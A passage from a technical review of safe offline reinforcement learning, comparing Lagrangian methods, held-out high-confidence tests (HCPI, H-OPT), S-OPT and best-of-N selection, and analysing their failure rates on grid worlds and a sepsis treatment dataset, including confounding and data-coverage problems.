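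The algorithm can also fail without warning in two ways. If the limit is impossible to meet, say 0.04 in the example, the multiplier rises to B and stays there. The algorithm then chooses policy 2 in every round, the gap closes, and the returned policy has a cost of 0.05. If B is too small, say 2, the multiplier never reaches 2.4, so the algorithm chooses policy 1 in every round and returns a policy with a cost of 0.30. After the algorithm stops, a user should therefore check whether the estimated cost exceeds the limit and whether the total multiplier has reached B.

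### Concentrability

The condition on β is called concentrability. Take any sequence of policies, run it for t steps, and look at how likely each state and action then is. Divide this by how common the same state and action are in the data. β(t) is the largest ratio over all states, actions and sequences of policies, and the coefficient in the theorem is a discounted sum:

β = (1 − γ)² · Σ_t t·γ^(t−1)·β(t)

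A finite β means that the data contain every state and action that any policy could reach, including bad policies that nobody would deploy.

Le and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a combination lock. The states form a row, action R moves one state forward, and action L goes back to the start. Only the last state gives a reward. If the baseline chooses R half the time, it makes ten correct moves in a row once in 1,024 attempts, and twenty once in about a million. A policy that always chooses R succeeds every time, so the ratio of the two probabilities is enormous, and no method can evaluate that policy without a huge number of records. Even a finite β can make the bound too loose to be useful, since a β of a million multiplies the data error by a thousand.

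The paper gives a simple condition that bounds β. If the baseline gives every action a probability above 1/M in every state, and no policy makes any state more than L times as common as it is in the data, then β is at most LM. A user who knows the baseline can check M. For example, M is infinite if doctors never give a certain drug to patients in a certain condition.

The user can't check L, because computing it requires knowing how often the worst possible policy reaches each state, including states that the baseline avoids and the log therefore omits. The log holds no information about those states, so a harmless gap in the data looks the same as a disastrous one. Satija and colleagues' main objection is that they see no tractable way to estimate L. They also note that it may be infinite when data are scarce.

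### The experiments of 2019

Le and colleagues tested the method on two simulated problems. The first was an 8 × 8 frozen lake with four moves, in which an episode ends at the goal or in a hole. They collected 5,000 episodes and limited the probability of falling into a hole to 0.1, about 75 percent of the data-collecting policy's rate. The learned policy stayed within the limit throughout. It did about as well at reaching the goal as a policy trained by direct interaction without any limit, and clearly beat the data-collecting policy on both measures.

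This is an easy test of a cost limit because falling into a hole also prevents the policy from reaching the goal, so even a policy trained for reward alone has reason to avoid holes. The main text and the appendix describe the data policy differently. In the main text, it follows the shortest path with some random moves, while in the appendix it moves at random 95 percent of the time. The experiment used a step size of 50, but the convergence theorem would require about 0.0008 to reach a gap of 0.1 with the same B, so the fast convergence isn't evidence for the theorem.

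The second problem was to drive a racing car using 96 × 96 color images of the track and 12 combinations of steering, gas and brake. The data were about 1,500 drives, with 94,000 transitions, collected while training an ordinary reinforcement learner. The two costs were the amount of braking and the distance from the center of the lane, and Le and colleagues limited each to 75 percent of what the ordinary learner incurred. Here the objectives do conflict, since a fast driver cuts corners and brakes hard.

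The mixture broke the braking limit in the first rounds and then met both limits, while driving about as fast as the learner without limits. Almost all of the individual policies in the mixture also met the limits, so choosing among them at random mattered less than in the two-policy example. Only about 10 percent of the policies from a search over a grid of fixed penalty weights met both limits, and none did when the search used a linear learning method.

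The car task also shows why fitted Q evaluation replaced importance weighting. A logged drive can have up to 469 steps, and the candidate policy always takes the same action in a given state. A drive's weight becomes 0 as soon as it departs from the candidate's choice, so importance weighting usually estimated the policy's value as 0. For a cost that counts up from zero, that estimate would make the policy look perfectly safe. Fitted Q evaluation was far more accurate on the car task and about as good as the best alternatives on the frozen lake.

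Each experiment used a single dataset for learning, so the results don't give a failure rate to compare with that of methods that test their candidates.

### Asking less of the data

Much of the need for coverage comes from the game. When the Lagrange multiplier is low, the best policy ignores cost, and this is often the policy least like the baseline. In the example, policy 1 is best in the first two rounds, when the multiplier is below 2.4. The method still has to estimate that policy's cost accurately, because the next multiplier depends on the estimate. If the data don't cover such a policy, the multiplier can move in the wrong direction or by the wrong amount.

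*Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (Ko, Tewari and Hong, 2025) avoids evaluating these intermediate policies. Its method also uses only a fixed log, but it learns a weight w(s, a) for each state and action, equal to how common the pair is under the new policy divided by how common it is in the data. A weighted average over the records then estimates the Lagrangian directly. The data need to cover only the states and actions that the best allowed policy visits, with this ratio at most C* for that policy. The returned policy's reward is within ε_n of the best possible, and it exceeds each cost limit by at most ε_n, where ε_n grows with C* and shrinks as 1/√n.

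This is a much weaker condition than concentrability, but the user still can't verify it because C* depends on the unknown best policy. The method also needs an upper bound on C* as an input. In the combination lock, the best policy always chooses R, so C* is enormous there too. The theorem also assumes that the function class contains the true values of every candidate policy, which Ko and colleagues call a strong assumption. As in the 2019 method, the output is a random draw from the policies of all the rounds. The guarantee therefore applies to the mixture, and any one draw could be a policy like policy 1.

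They also show how to choose B. If some policy keeps every cost at least φ below its limit, on a scale where each step's reward and the limits lie between 0 and 1, the correct multipliers add up to at most 1/φ. In the example, policy 2 is 0.10 below the limit, so the multiplier never needs to exceed 10.

In tests of eight methods on eight simulated robot tasks, with three cost limits and three random seeds for each, only this method kept its average cost within the limit on every task. Its cost averaged 30 percent of the limit, but its average normalized reward, 0.30, was the lowest of the eight. An imitation method called BC-Safe averaged 0.52 on reward and 82 percent of the allowed cost, though it exceeded the limit on some tasks. Ko and colleagues describe their method as competitive, but it seems to have achieved its safety by giving up reward.

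Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025), in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, ask how many samples the game needs with several costs. They assume a generative model, which means that the learner can pick any state and action and ask for as many next states as it likes. A good simulator allows this, but a hospital's records don't, so their numbers are a best case for anyone with only a log. With S states, A actions, m costs and an allowed error of ε, and leaving out constants and logarithms, they find:

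- mSA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples if the policy may exceed each limit by ε
- m³SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²φ²) samples if the policy may not exceed any limit at all

For the second result, the algorithm solves the problem with slightly stricter limits, so that the policy still meets the true limits despite the remaining error. This is possible only if some policy stays below every limit by a margin φ, which is hard to estimate. With two costs, each running up to 100, and γ = 0.99, the strict version takes 400 times as many samples when φ = 10 and 40,000 times as many when φ = 1. The factor m³ comes partly from how the proof counts possible combinations of Lagrange multipliers, and Buckley and colleagues think it could be improved.

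According to *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026), many current methods limit expected cost and also directly limit how far the new policy's action probabilities may diverge from the baseline's. This keeps the candidates near the data, as baseline bootstrapping does. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) gives guarantees for learning from comparisons between answers. Lagrange multipliers are also used to train language models.

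### Making the limit relative to the baseline

The 2019 guarantee compares the new policy with the best allowed policy and a fixed cost limit τ, not with the baseline. Satija and colleagues criticize the method for this, but a suitable τ mostly solves the problem. If τ is the baseline's true cost, the baseline meets the limit, so the best allowed policy earns at least as much reward as the baseline. A policy close to the best allowed one then has reward at most slightly below the baseline's and cost at most slightly above the baseline's.

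In practice the user knows the baseline's cost only from its average in the log. Setting τ to that average works poorly because the game raises the cost to the limit whenever a higher cost allows more reward. In the example, the mixture's cost is exactly 0.15, and a test without slack would almost always reject it. The user should set τ below the logged average before learning, by a margin that depends on the later test.

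Suppose the test will use 2,000 held-out records, and the paired difference in cost has a standard deviation of 0.4 per record. The standard error is then about 0.009. For the candidate to have an 80 percent chance of passing a 95 percent test, its true cost must be about 2.5 standard errors, or 0.022, below the baseline's, so τ becomes 0.128. The mixture then uses policy 1 in 31 percent of episodes, and its reward falls from 0.64 to 0.587. This loss of 0.053 is the tightening of 0.022 times the final multiplier of 2.4, which is the reward lost per unit of further tightening.

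After tightening, the baseline no longer meets the limit, so the best allowed policy may earn less than the baseline. Adding the reward as another constraint, C(π) ≤ C(π_b), with its own multiplier addresses this. The tightened limits may also be impossible to meet together, and the algorithm's output won't show it.

The user also has to allow for errors in fitted Q evaluation. One check is to run it on the baseline and compare the result with the average cost in the log. A large difference means the regression is unreliable, but a small one is only mildly reassuring because the data cover the baseline better than any other policy.

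The last step is to test the finished mixture on records that weren't used in learning, and to keep the baseline if the mixture fails. The estimates from the game can't replace this test because the policy player searched for policies that look good on those same estimates, so it tends to choose ones whose costs the regression has underestimated. In an importance-weighted test, a record's weight under the mixture is the average of its weights under the separate policies, here 0.4 times its weight under policy 1 plus 0.6 times its weight under policy 2. These must be whole-episode weights, because the mixture draws its policy once per episode, not at every step.

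## Testing a candidate on held-out data: constrained high-confidence policy improvement

A Lagrangian game, like any search, tends to pick policies that its own data flatter. High-confidence policy improvement (HCPI), which Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2015, deals with this by testing the candidate on records that the search never touched:

1. Split the log at random into a training part and a test part.
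2. Build a candidate from the training part, by any method.
3. Use the test part to compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's return for every signal, with each cost written as a negative reward.
4. Deploy the candidate if every bound clears the baseline's return on that signal.
5. Otherwise, return the fallback.

The guarantee comes entirely from steps 3 and 4, so step 2 can use approximate methods. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) describes HCPI algorithms that choose their candidate with weighted importance sampling. This estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records, which makes it less noisy but biased. The bias can lead to a poor candidate, but the safety test doesn't use this estimate.

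Splitting the data widens the margin in the test only slightly. If a fifth of the records go to training, the margin is about 12 percent wider than it would be if all of them were used for the test.

H-OPT, the multi-objective version by Satija and colleagues, maximizes the user's weighted sum of the signals, estimated on the training part. For every signal k, it also requires that, on the test part,

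estimate_k − margin_k(δ/d) ≥ μ_k

Here d is the number of signals and μ_k is the baseline's average return in the log. Solving this directly is hard, so in practice H-OPT learns one policy from the training part and blends it with the baseline in ten proportions, from 10 to 100 percent learned policy. It then returns the best blend that passes the test, or the baseline if none does. A blend mixes the action probabilities at every step, unlike the mixture from the Lagrangian game, which draws one policy per episode.

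### Two ways to compute the bound

H-OPT can compute its margin with Student's t-test or an empirical Bernstein inequality. The t-test assumes that the average of the weighted returns is normally distributed, which is only approximately true. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* calls an algorithm "semi-safe" if its guarantee would hold if a reasonable but false assumption were true. The bootstrap, which resamples the test records many times and calculates the bound from the spread of the resulting averages, is also semi-safe.

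The empirical Bernstein bound needs no such assumption. The weighted returns must be nonnegative, and the user cuts any value above a chosen c down to c. With n records, an average ȳ and a standard deviation s after the cut, the bound is

ȳ − √(2s² ln(2/δ)/n) − 7c·ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

Capping large values can only lower the average, so the result is still a valid lower bound. The last term lowers the bound further to allow for rare, large values that the sample may have missed.

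In the insulin example, the candidate's estimated reward is 0.74, the baseline's is 0.58 and the largest weighted reward is 2.7. With a thousand single-meal records, δ = 0.05 and c = 2.7, the t-test gives a lower bound of 0.69 and the Bernstein inequality gives 0.63. The t-test needs about 100 records to support the candidate, and the Bernstein bound needs about 530. This gap grows quickly with longer episodes. With ten meals per episode, a weighted return can reach 531,441. If weighted returns are not cut off at c, the last term of the Bernstein bound alone exceeds the candidate's gain of 1.6 until the log holds nearly 3 million episodes.

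Satija and colleagues tried both bounds, found the Bernstein version very conservative, and used the t-test in all their experiments. Their setting of c = 0.5 may explain part of the conservatism. The Bernstein bound can never exceed c, so if returns range from 0 to 1, no candidate could pass against a baseline that scores above 0.5.

They accept that the t-test can let through more bad policies than δ allows, but consider this unlikely in practice. For costs it is a real danger. Suppose the baseline gives a drug to 1 patient in 1,000 and the candidate would give it to 1 in 10. The drug always causes harm and no other treatment does, so the candidate harms 10 percent of patients. In a log of 500 records, there is a 61 percent chance that nobody received the drug. The estimated harm and its standard deviation are then both 0, so the upper bound is also 0. Under any positive slack, the t-test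 therefore passes this candidate at least 61 percent of the time, even though its stated error rate is 5 percent.

Importance-weighted data are often skewed like this. The Bernstein bound avoids the error here because c must be 100 to cover the largest possible weight, which makes the last term exceed 1.

The average weight is also an easy check for missing evidence. It should be about 1, but in a log without the drug every record has a weight of 0.90. The missing 0.10 is the share of patients for whom the log holds no evidence. Estimating the share of patients who are unharmed, instead of the share harmed, is cautious because it counts these patients as harmed.

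### What blending achieves

As in the clinic, blending the candidate with the baseline doesn't help a paired test of a single decision with no slack, because it shrinks the mean and the standard deviation by the same factor. H-OPT, however, treats the baseline's average as exact, so blends are harder to certify than the undiluted candidate. A blend close to the baseline gains almost nothing, but its confidence margin is nearly as wide as the margin for the baseline's own average. The baseline itself would fail the test, since its lower bound is always below its average.

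Importance weights multiply across the decisions in an episode, so the average squared weight grows with episode length. In the insulin example, it is 2 for one meal and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 for ten. With a blend of 20 percent candidate and 80 percent baseline, it is 1.04¹⁰ ≈ 1.5 for ten meals. The table gives the number of records needed for a 50 percent chance of passing the reward test at δ = 0.05 with no slack. In the last column, each record is an undiscounted episode of ten meals that don't affect one another.

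| Share of candidate in the blend | One meal, baseline treated as exact | One meal, paired | Ten meals, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 70 | 80,000 |
| 50% | 140 | 70 | 2,000 |
| 20% | 280 | 70 | 570 |
| 10% | 620 | 70 | 450 |

The normal approximation behind these figures is poor for the undiluted candidate over ten meals, so 80,000 is only a rough guide. Blending gives up part of the reward gain to make passing the test more likely. With 1,000 ten-meal episodes, the 20 percent blend would probably pass and raise the reward by 0.32 per episode, while the full candidate would probably fail, although its gain is 1.6 per episode.

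Slack is the other case in which blending helps. Let U be the upper bound on the full candidate's rise in cost. For a single decision, the bound for a blend with a share s of the candidate is sU, so the blend passes whenever

s ≤ ζ/U

In the insulin example, the candidate raises the cost by 0.08, and with a thousand meal records U is about 0.094. With a slack of 0.02, the full candidate therefore fails, but a blend with s = 0.2 passes. The blend raises the reward by 0.032 and the cost by 0.016. Blending scales the harm down enough to fit within the slack, but the patient still has slightly more low blood sugar than before.

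### What the shortcuts do to δ

In practice, H-OPT departs from its proof by treating the baseline's average return in the log as its true return and by testing ten blends on the same records without correcting for the number of tests.

Treating the baseline's average as exact can make a test too lenient, as it did in one version of the clinic example, but in the meal example it makes the test stricter. There, if the candidate were no better than the baseline but its data were just as noisy, it would pass about 2.5 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

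Testing ten blends could in principle multiply the error by ten. In the meal example, however, the full candidate is the easiest of the ten to certify, so it passes whenever any blend passes, and ten tests make a mistake exactly as often as one. This argument fails for long episodes, where the diluted blends are easier to certify and can pass on their own. H-OPT's error rate may therefore have stayed low in experiments more because of a favorable setting than because of the method.

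A user can restore the guarantee by testing each blend at a tenth of the error level, or by choosing the blend before the test. The algorithms in *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* support the second option by using training data to predict the lower bound that a test set of m records would give. With a t-test, the prediction is the training average minus t·s/√m. The user can search hundreds of blends, pick one whose predicted bounds satisfy every limit with some margin, and test only that one at the full error level.

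*Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) runs a t-test on each of several candidates using one test set, and controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of bad policies among those that pass. This is enough if the user deploys one of the passing policies at random, because the chance of picking a bad one then equals that rate. It isn't enough if the user picks the policy with the best estimate or needs every passing policy to be good.

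The risk of error again adds up when the test is repeated. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) describes a driving agent that replaces its current policy whenever the candidate's bootstrap lower bound exceeds the current policy's plain estimate on the same test data. The new policy then becomes the baseline for the next round, and the paper predicts that performance will rise with every round. But by Thomas's correction, the chance of at least one bad replacement can reach kδ after k rounds, even before counting the uncertainty in the current policy's estimate.

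### The grid-world comparison

Satija and colleagues compared these methods in a simulator, where they could compute every policy's true returns. They generated 100 random grids of 10 × 10 cells. An agent starts in one corner, earns 1,000 for reaching the opposite one, and loses 1 for every other step. Each cell is a pit with probability 0.3, and a second signal is −1 for each action taken in a pit. Moves fail with a probability that differs by cell and direction.

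The baselines mixed a good policy, weighted at 10, 40, 70 or 90 percent, with random moves. The logs held 10, 50, 500 or 2,000 episodes, and the user's weights on the two signals also varied. Each average covers 12 combinations of weights and baseline on the 100 grids, or 1,200 runs. The experiments used δ = 0.1 and counted a run as a failure if the new policy was worse than the baseline on either signal by any amount.

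| Method | How it works | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Maximizes the weighted sum in the estimated model | High at every log size |
| Weighted sum with advantage constraints | Also requires every signal to be no worse in the estimated model | High with few episodes, then falls |
| S-OPT, ε = 0.1 | Adds a limit on changes where data are scarce | Below 10 percent at every size |
| H-OPT | Tests blends on held-out data | Below 10 percent at every size |
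| Lagrangian game | Adjusts a price on the cost, with no final test | High, especially with few episodes |

The second row of the table shows how much the error budget in S-OPT matters. The advantage constraints alone are nearly enough when the estimated model is accurate, but with ten episodes the model is often wrong, and the constraints then limit the wrong quantities.

Both S-OPT and H-OPT improved more as the logs grew. As expected, S-OPT had a higher failure rate at ε = 1 than at 0.1. On a single grid examined more closely, the unprotected methods broke the limits more often when the baseline was good, since a good baseline leaves less room for mistakes.

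The researchers also tuned each method's settings. S-OPT then gained more than H-OPT from the same number of episodes, with a failure rate still below 10 percent. The larger gain is plausible because S-OPT learns from the whole log and avoids importance weights. But the researchers chose the settings by running the candidates on one random grid, discarding those that broke a limit in the true environment, and keeping the one with the largest gain. A hospital with only a log couldn't tune this way because it can't test candidates in the true environment. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* says a safety guarantee should hold however the user tunes the settings, and S-OPT with a tuned ε doesn't meet that standard.

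H-OPT's held-out test needs only the probabilities of the logged actions under both policies, so it still works when the records leave out part of the situation, provided the baseline didn't act on the missing part. The grid can't show this advantage over S-OPT, which needs a finite list of states that capture everything relevant about the past.

These figures are averages over many random environments, so they support a weaker claim than the frequentist guarantee, which limits the failure rate in every environment. A method that failed half the time in one in ten grids and never in the others would have an average failure rate of 5 percent.

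#### The Lagrangian method

Satija and colleagues tested the method of Le and colleagues by adapting its published code to the same task. The method had a high failure rate, particularly with small logs, where no combination of settings they tried lowered it. In some of these runs the gap between the two players had closed, so the algorithm had converged and its stopping rule did not detect the failure. Of the settings, the step size for the multiplier mattered most.

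Satija and colleagues blame the method's reliance on concentrability, which is a fair explanation when there are ten episodes. Another possible cause is the cap on the multipliers, which they set at 10 after trying values from 1 to 100. At γ = 0.99, reaching the goal one step later lowers the reward by up to 10 points, and a detour around a pit usually takes two extra moves. If the rewards kept their original scale, a penalty of 10 for each step in a pit could be too small to make the detour worthwhile.

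The comparison also pits the Lagrangian method, which has no safety test, against two methods with built-in protection. A user could run the Lagrangian policy through the same held-out test and use the baseline if the policy fails. This would lower the failure rate to roughly H-OPT's, but with small logs the procedure would mostly return the baseline.

#### Adding more objectives

In the experiment with several kinds of pit, the user put all the weight on reaching the goal, so the pit signals served only as constraints. With up to 17 signals in total, there was again some value of ε at which S-OPT improved on the baseline more than H-OPT did and failed less than 10 percent of the time. With more than 17, there was no clear pattern, and both methods mostly returned the baseline.

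This experiment used only ten random grids, which is too few to check a 10 percent failure rate. Ten grids without a failure are consistent with a true rate as high as 26 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. The result is better evidence about usefulness than about safety. It also doesn't show that 17 is a general limit, since more policies would satisfy all the constraints in a task where the costs tend to fall together.

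### Learning when to leave the baseline alone

Blending dilutes the candidate equally for every patient. It would be better to keep the changes that have strong support and drop the rest, as the abstention method of Sawarni and colleagues does for a choice between two treatments. It builds its candidates in four steps:

1. On half of the training data, find the rule with the highest estimated value among a set of simple rules.
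2. Collect all the other rules whose estimated value is nearly as high.
3. For each of these, make a version that abstains wherever it disagrees with the best rule.
4. On the other half, choose the version with the highest value, where each abstention counts as the average of the two treatments plus a small bonus p.

If two rules look almost equally good but treat a patient differently, the data probably don't show which treatment is better for that patient. A larger bonus p leads to more abstention. The experiments used p = 0, 0.01, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20.

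Abstaining for some patients can reduce the number of records a test needs. Suppose a new rule changes treatment for everyone. Half of the patients gain 0.2 on average, the other half gain nothing, and the paired difference has a standard deviation of 1 within each half. A test at δ = 0.05 needs about 270 records for an even chance of passing, and blending the rule with the baseline doesn't change that. If the rule abstains for the second half, the average gain is still 0.1, but those patients no longer add noise, so the test needs only about 140 records.

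The simulations compared the abstaining method with two versions of HCPI, one using a t-test and one using a confidence interval on clipped returns. They varied the noise in the outcomes and the gap between the baseline and the best policy. The abstaining method did best with 1,000 records or more. Its test uses a normal approximation, so like the t-test it is semi-safe.

The method certifies a single outcome, so cost would need its own test, and a candidate would have to pass both. Changing the search is harder. It currently abstains where the evidence on reward is weak, so it will still change treatment for patients who clearly gain reward but also suffer more harm. The candidates would then keep failing the cost test, and a larger bonus p wouldn't necessarily remove the harmful changes. The search would have to abstain for those patients too, for instance by discarding, before step 2,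 any rule whose estimated cost exceeds the baseline's.

### Choosing N in best-of-N sampling

For language models, a single number, such as the N in best-of-N sampling, can set how far the policy departs from the baseline. Schweisthal and colleagues choose N from logged answers. Their main technical problem is that computing importance weights requires the probability of a whole answer, which companies that sell access to a model often don't reveal.

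They avoid it by using ranks. Let F be the share of fresh answers from the model that score no higher than the logged one. If ties are negligible, the logged answer's weight under best-of-N is

w = N · F^(N−1)

The user can estimate F by sampling more answers to the same prompt and scoring them. With N = 8, an answer that beats 90 percent of the others has a weight of 8 × 0.9⁷ ≈ 3.8, and a median answer has a weight of 0.06. When N is large, a few top answers get nearly all the weight. The average squared weight is N²/(2N − 1), so a thousand logged answers give an effective sample size of about 234 when N = 8 and about 8 when N = 256.

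To reduce noise, the method predicts each answer's reward with a separate model and uses the weights only to correct the prediction errors. On the math problems with N = 256, confidence intervals from weights alone were 1.7 to 5.5 times as wide as those from the corrected estimate. In a synthetic test with poor predictions, the corrected estimate's 95 percent interval contained the true value 94 percent of the time at N = 256, compared with 89 percent for weights alone. The predictions alone gave very narrow intervals that never contained the true value.

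The selection rule picks the N with the highest lower bound on the improvement, and a bootstrap makes the bounds hold for every N at once. Extending the rule to a cost, such as the rate of harmful answers, would be fairly simple because the weights depend only on the scores, so the same weights apply to any logged outcome. For each prompt, the user would need the cost of the logged answer and, ideally, a model that predicts costs.

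The bootstrap would then have to cover reward and cost together for every N. Separate 95 percent bounds wouldn't be enough, because a small N might fail on reward and a large N on cost. Each mistake could happen up to 5 percent of the time, for a total of up to 10 percent. The user would deploy an N only if its lower bound on the reward gain were above zero and its upper bound on the rise in cost were below the slack. If no N qualified, the rule would return N = 1.

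## Medical treatment policies learned from patient records

Researchers can compute a policy's true return in a grid world and check whether a guarantee held, but with patient records they can only estimate the return. Satija and colleagues applied S-OPT, which limits changes where data are scarce, and H-OPT, which tests policies on held-out records, to intensive care data from patients with sepsis. The two methods changed little when survival was the only goal, and the certificates depended heavily on how researchers represented patients as data.

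### The sepsis study

The records come from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care stays, and cover 20,954 patients, of whom 2,888 died. Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but the best doses for a given patient are uncertain.

The researchers cut each stay into four-hour windows and described each window by 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. A clustering program sorted the windows into 750 groups, which serve as the states. Fluids and vasopressors each have five dose levels, including none, which gives 25 possible treatments. The reward at the end of the record is 100 if the patient survives and −100 if not. The discount factor γ is 0.99. A treatment has a cost of 10 in any state where it appears fewer than 10 times in the training records.

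The clinicians' survival score follows almost directly from the death rate. Without discounting, the average reward would be 100 × (18,066 − 2,888)/20,954 = 72.4. Survivors spent an average of 57 hours in intensive care, or about 14 windows, and discounting over that time lowers the score to about 64, close to the reported 64.78.

The table gives the scores when the user puts all the weight on survival. They are averages over ten random splits of the patients into 70 percent for training, 10 percent for tuning and 20 percent for testing. The scores come from a doubly robust estimator, which predicts outcomes with a model and uses importance weights to correct the prediction errors.

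| Policy | Survival (higher is better) | Rare treatment (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 64.78 | 13.58 |
| Maximize survival only | 97.68 | 27.64 |
| Maximize survival with advantage constraints | 91.62 | 15.18 |
| S-OPT | 66.11 | 13.42 |
| H-OPT | 65.95 | 13.37 |

Only S-OPT and H-OPT stay within the clinicians' cost, and H-OPT almost certainly does so by returning the clinicians' own policy. In another experiment in the same paper, Satija and colleagues report a survival score of 65.95 for the clinicians on the test set. H-OPT also gets exactly the same scores from a second estimator, the weighted doubly robust estimator, which rescales the importance weights. The two estimators agree exactly for the clinicians, whose weights are all 1, but differ for almost every policy that departs from the clinicians'.

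H-OPT's 1.17-point gain over the first row is therefore not a real gain. Its scores did not vary over the ten runs, while the clinicians' score varied by 0.90, so the two rows probably come from different test sets. H-OPT did move away from the baseline when the user put weight on avoiding rare treatments. With equal weights on both signals, it scored 86.37 on survival and 2.58 on cost.

S-OPT's policy is also close to the clinicians'. The reported row uses an error budget of ε = 0.01. By the formula for the error terms, that budget lets S-OPT move only about 0.2 percent of the probability between two treatments with 138 records each, which is the average count for the clinicians' favorite treatment in a state. A larger budget raises the survival score, but the two estimators then disagree about the cost:

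| ε | Survival, doubly robust | Survival, weighted | Cost, doubly robust | Cost, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clinicians) | 64.78 | 64.78 | 13.58 | 13.58 |
| 0.01 | 66.11 | 66.05 | 13.42 | 13.46 |
| 0.1 | 73.70 | 71.96 | 12.30 | 13.80 |
| 0.5 | 78.19 | 81.01 | 16.21 | 13.10 |
| 1 | 84.03 | 87.11 | 15.54 | 12.17 |
| No limit | 91.62 | 92.68 | 15.18 | 13.56 |

At ε = 0.1, the policy meets the cost limit on the first estimator but breaks it on the second. At ε = 0.5, at ε = 1 and with no limit on ε, it breaks the cost limit on the first and meets it on the second. At ε = 5, it breaks the limit on both, with costs of 15.39 and 13.71. A hospital that wanted the extra survival would have to decide which estimator to trust, and it couldn't determine that from the records.

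### Fewer vasopressors

In 722 of the 750 states, the treatment that clinicians chose most often included no vasopressors. Satija and colleagues counted how many of these 722 states each learned policy would treat with vasopressors. They also calculated the average number of records that supported each policy's choices across all 750 states.

| Policy | States given vasopressors, of 722 | Large doses among them | Records per recommended treatment |
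|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize survival only | 562 | 295 | 5.3 |
| S-OPT, equal weights | 93 | 47 | 61.0 |
| S-OPT, all weight on avoiding rare treatments | 134 | 70 | 56.1 |

S-OPT's error budget probably explains little of the large drop from 562 to 93. With equal weights, S-OPT's scores in the main results equal those of the method with advantage constraints and no budget. They also equal S-OPT's own scores at ε = 10 or higher, where the budget no longer restricts a switch between two common treatments. Tuning on the validation patients had in effect removed the budget. The two S-OPT policies in the comparison are cautious mainly because the user gave weight to avoiding rare treatments.

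Deleting rare treatments from the training data is a simpler approach, but it can remove treatments that a good policy needs. When Satija and colleagues tried this with a cut-off of 100 records, the policy that maximized survival scored 11.26, far below the clinicians' 65.95. Their own method, which keeps the rare treatments but penalizes their use, scored 86.75 with the same cut-off.

### Six patients who survived

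The rare-treatment cost responds to a criticism made by Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) in *Trajectory Inspection*. They rebuilt a sepsis policy published in 2018 by Komorowski and colleagues, whose data preparation Satija and colleagues also used. Ji and colleagues looked for states where the policy recommended much more aggressive treatment than doctors usually gave, then read the medical notes of patients in those states.

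In one such state, most measurements were close to normal. Doctors usually gave 30 milliliters of fluid, just enough to keep the intravenous line open, and no vasopressors. The learned policy recommended 848 milliliters and a moderate vasopressor dose. The state occurred 632 times in the training data. Doctors chose the recommended treatment 6 times, and all 6 patients survived. Of the 161 patients who had the usual treatment, 148 (92 percent) survived.

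Six survivors out of six is very weak evidence that the aggressive treatment is better than one with a 92 percent survival rate. If the aggressive treatment also had a survival rate of 92 percent, all six patients would survive about 60 percent of the time. Even a survival rate of 61 percent would produce the same result about one time in twenty. The patient whose notes were reviewed was recovering well from heart surgery and had shown signs of fluid in the lungs, which more fluid would probably have made worse.

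Ji and colleagues found that this pattern was common when they examined the 100 states where the recommended treatment was rarest. Doctors' usual treatment included no vasopressors in 99 of them, while the learned policy recommended vasopressors in 87. The original work had removed treatments with fewer than 5 records, so a treatment with 6 was still allowed. Under Satija and colleagues' rule, such a treatment adds 10 points to the constraint cost each time it is used, and the baseline-relative limit stops a policy from relying on such treatments more than the clinicians did.

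### Reasons that the records leave out

Putting a constraint cost on rare treatments protects against errors from small samples but not against confounding, which arises when doctors choose a treatment for reasons that also affect the outcome and aren't recorded in the data.

Suppose one state contains 1,000 patients. Half are sicker than the others, which doctors can see at the bedside but the database doesn't record. A drug lowers the death rate from 50 to 40 percent for the sicker patients and from 10 to 8 percent for the rest. Doctors give it to 80 percent of the sicker patients and 20 percent of the others.

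| | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 400 sicker, 100 others | 160 + 8 = 168 | 33.6% |
| Untreated | 100 sicker, 400 others | 50 + 40 = 90 | 18.0% |

The drug helps everyone, yet treated patients die almost twice as often as untreated patients. A candidate policy that never gives the drug has an estimated death rate of 18 percent, against 25.8 percent for the doctors' policy, but its true death rate would be 30 percent. At δ = 0.05, the paired held-out test would have an even chance of certifying this policy with only about 110 records, and would almost certainly certify it with more. The failure probability δ accounts only for sampling error, which is not the cause of this mistake.

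Something similar happens with real sepsis data. Ji and colleagues cite studies in which a policy of giving no drugs scored well against current practice under the same methods used to justify learned policies. Their own two case studies each depended on a fact missing from the data. One patient had just had bypass surgery, and the other had lung cancer. Satija and colleagues use 48 variables, including a summary score of other illnesses that Ji and colleagues' version of the data left out, but none of them records why the patient was admitted.

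Doctors may also have a different aim from the one in the reward. The patient with lung cancer chose comfort over further aggressive treatment and died soon afterwards, so a program that scores only survival would treat his doctors' decisions as mistakes.

### Turning patients into states

The guarantee for S-OPT assumes that the state contains everything about the past that matters for what happens next. Satija and colleagues note this as a caveat, since they took over the grouping into 750 clusters from earlier work. Ji and colleagues found several ways in which such a model goes wrong, even when it has plenty of data:

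- The data stop after 20 windows, or 80 hours. If a patient was still in intensive care then, the earlier work added an artificial last step straight to survival or death, depending on what happened within 90 days. The model doesn't know what time it is, so it spreads these endings over all the windows and overestimates the chance that a stay ends early.
- Each window records the highest vasopressor dose in four hours, although blood pressure responds within half an hour. A patient who came off the drug early in the last window therefore counts as leaving on it. In the training data, 4.9 percent of discharges that led to survival ended with a vasopressor. In stays simulated under the learned policy, the figure was 52.8 percent.

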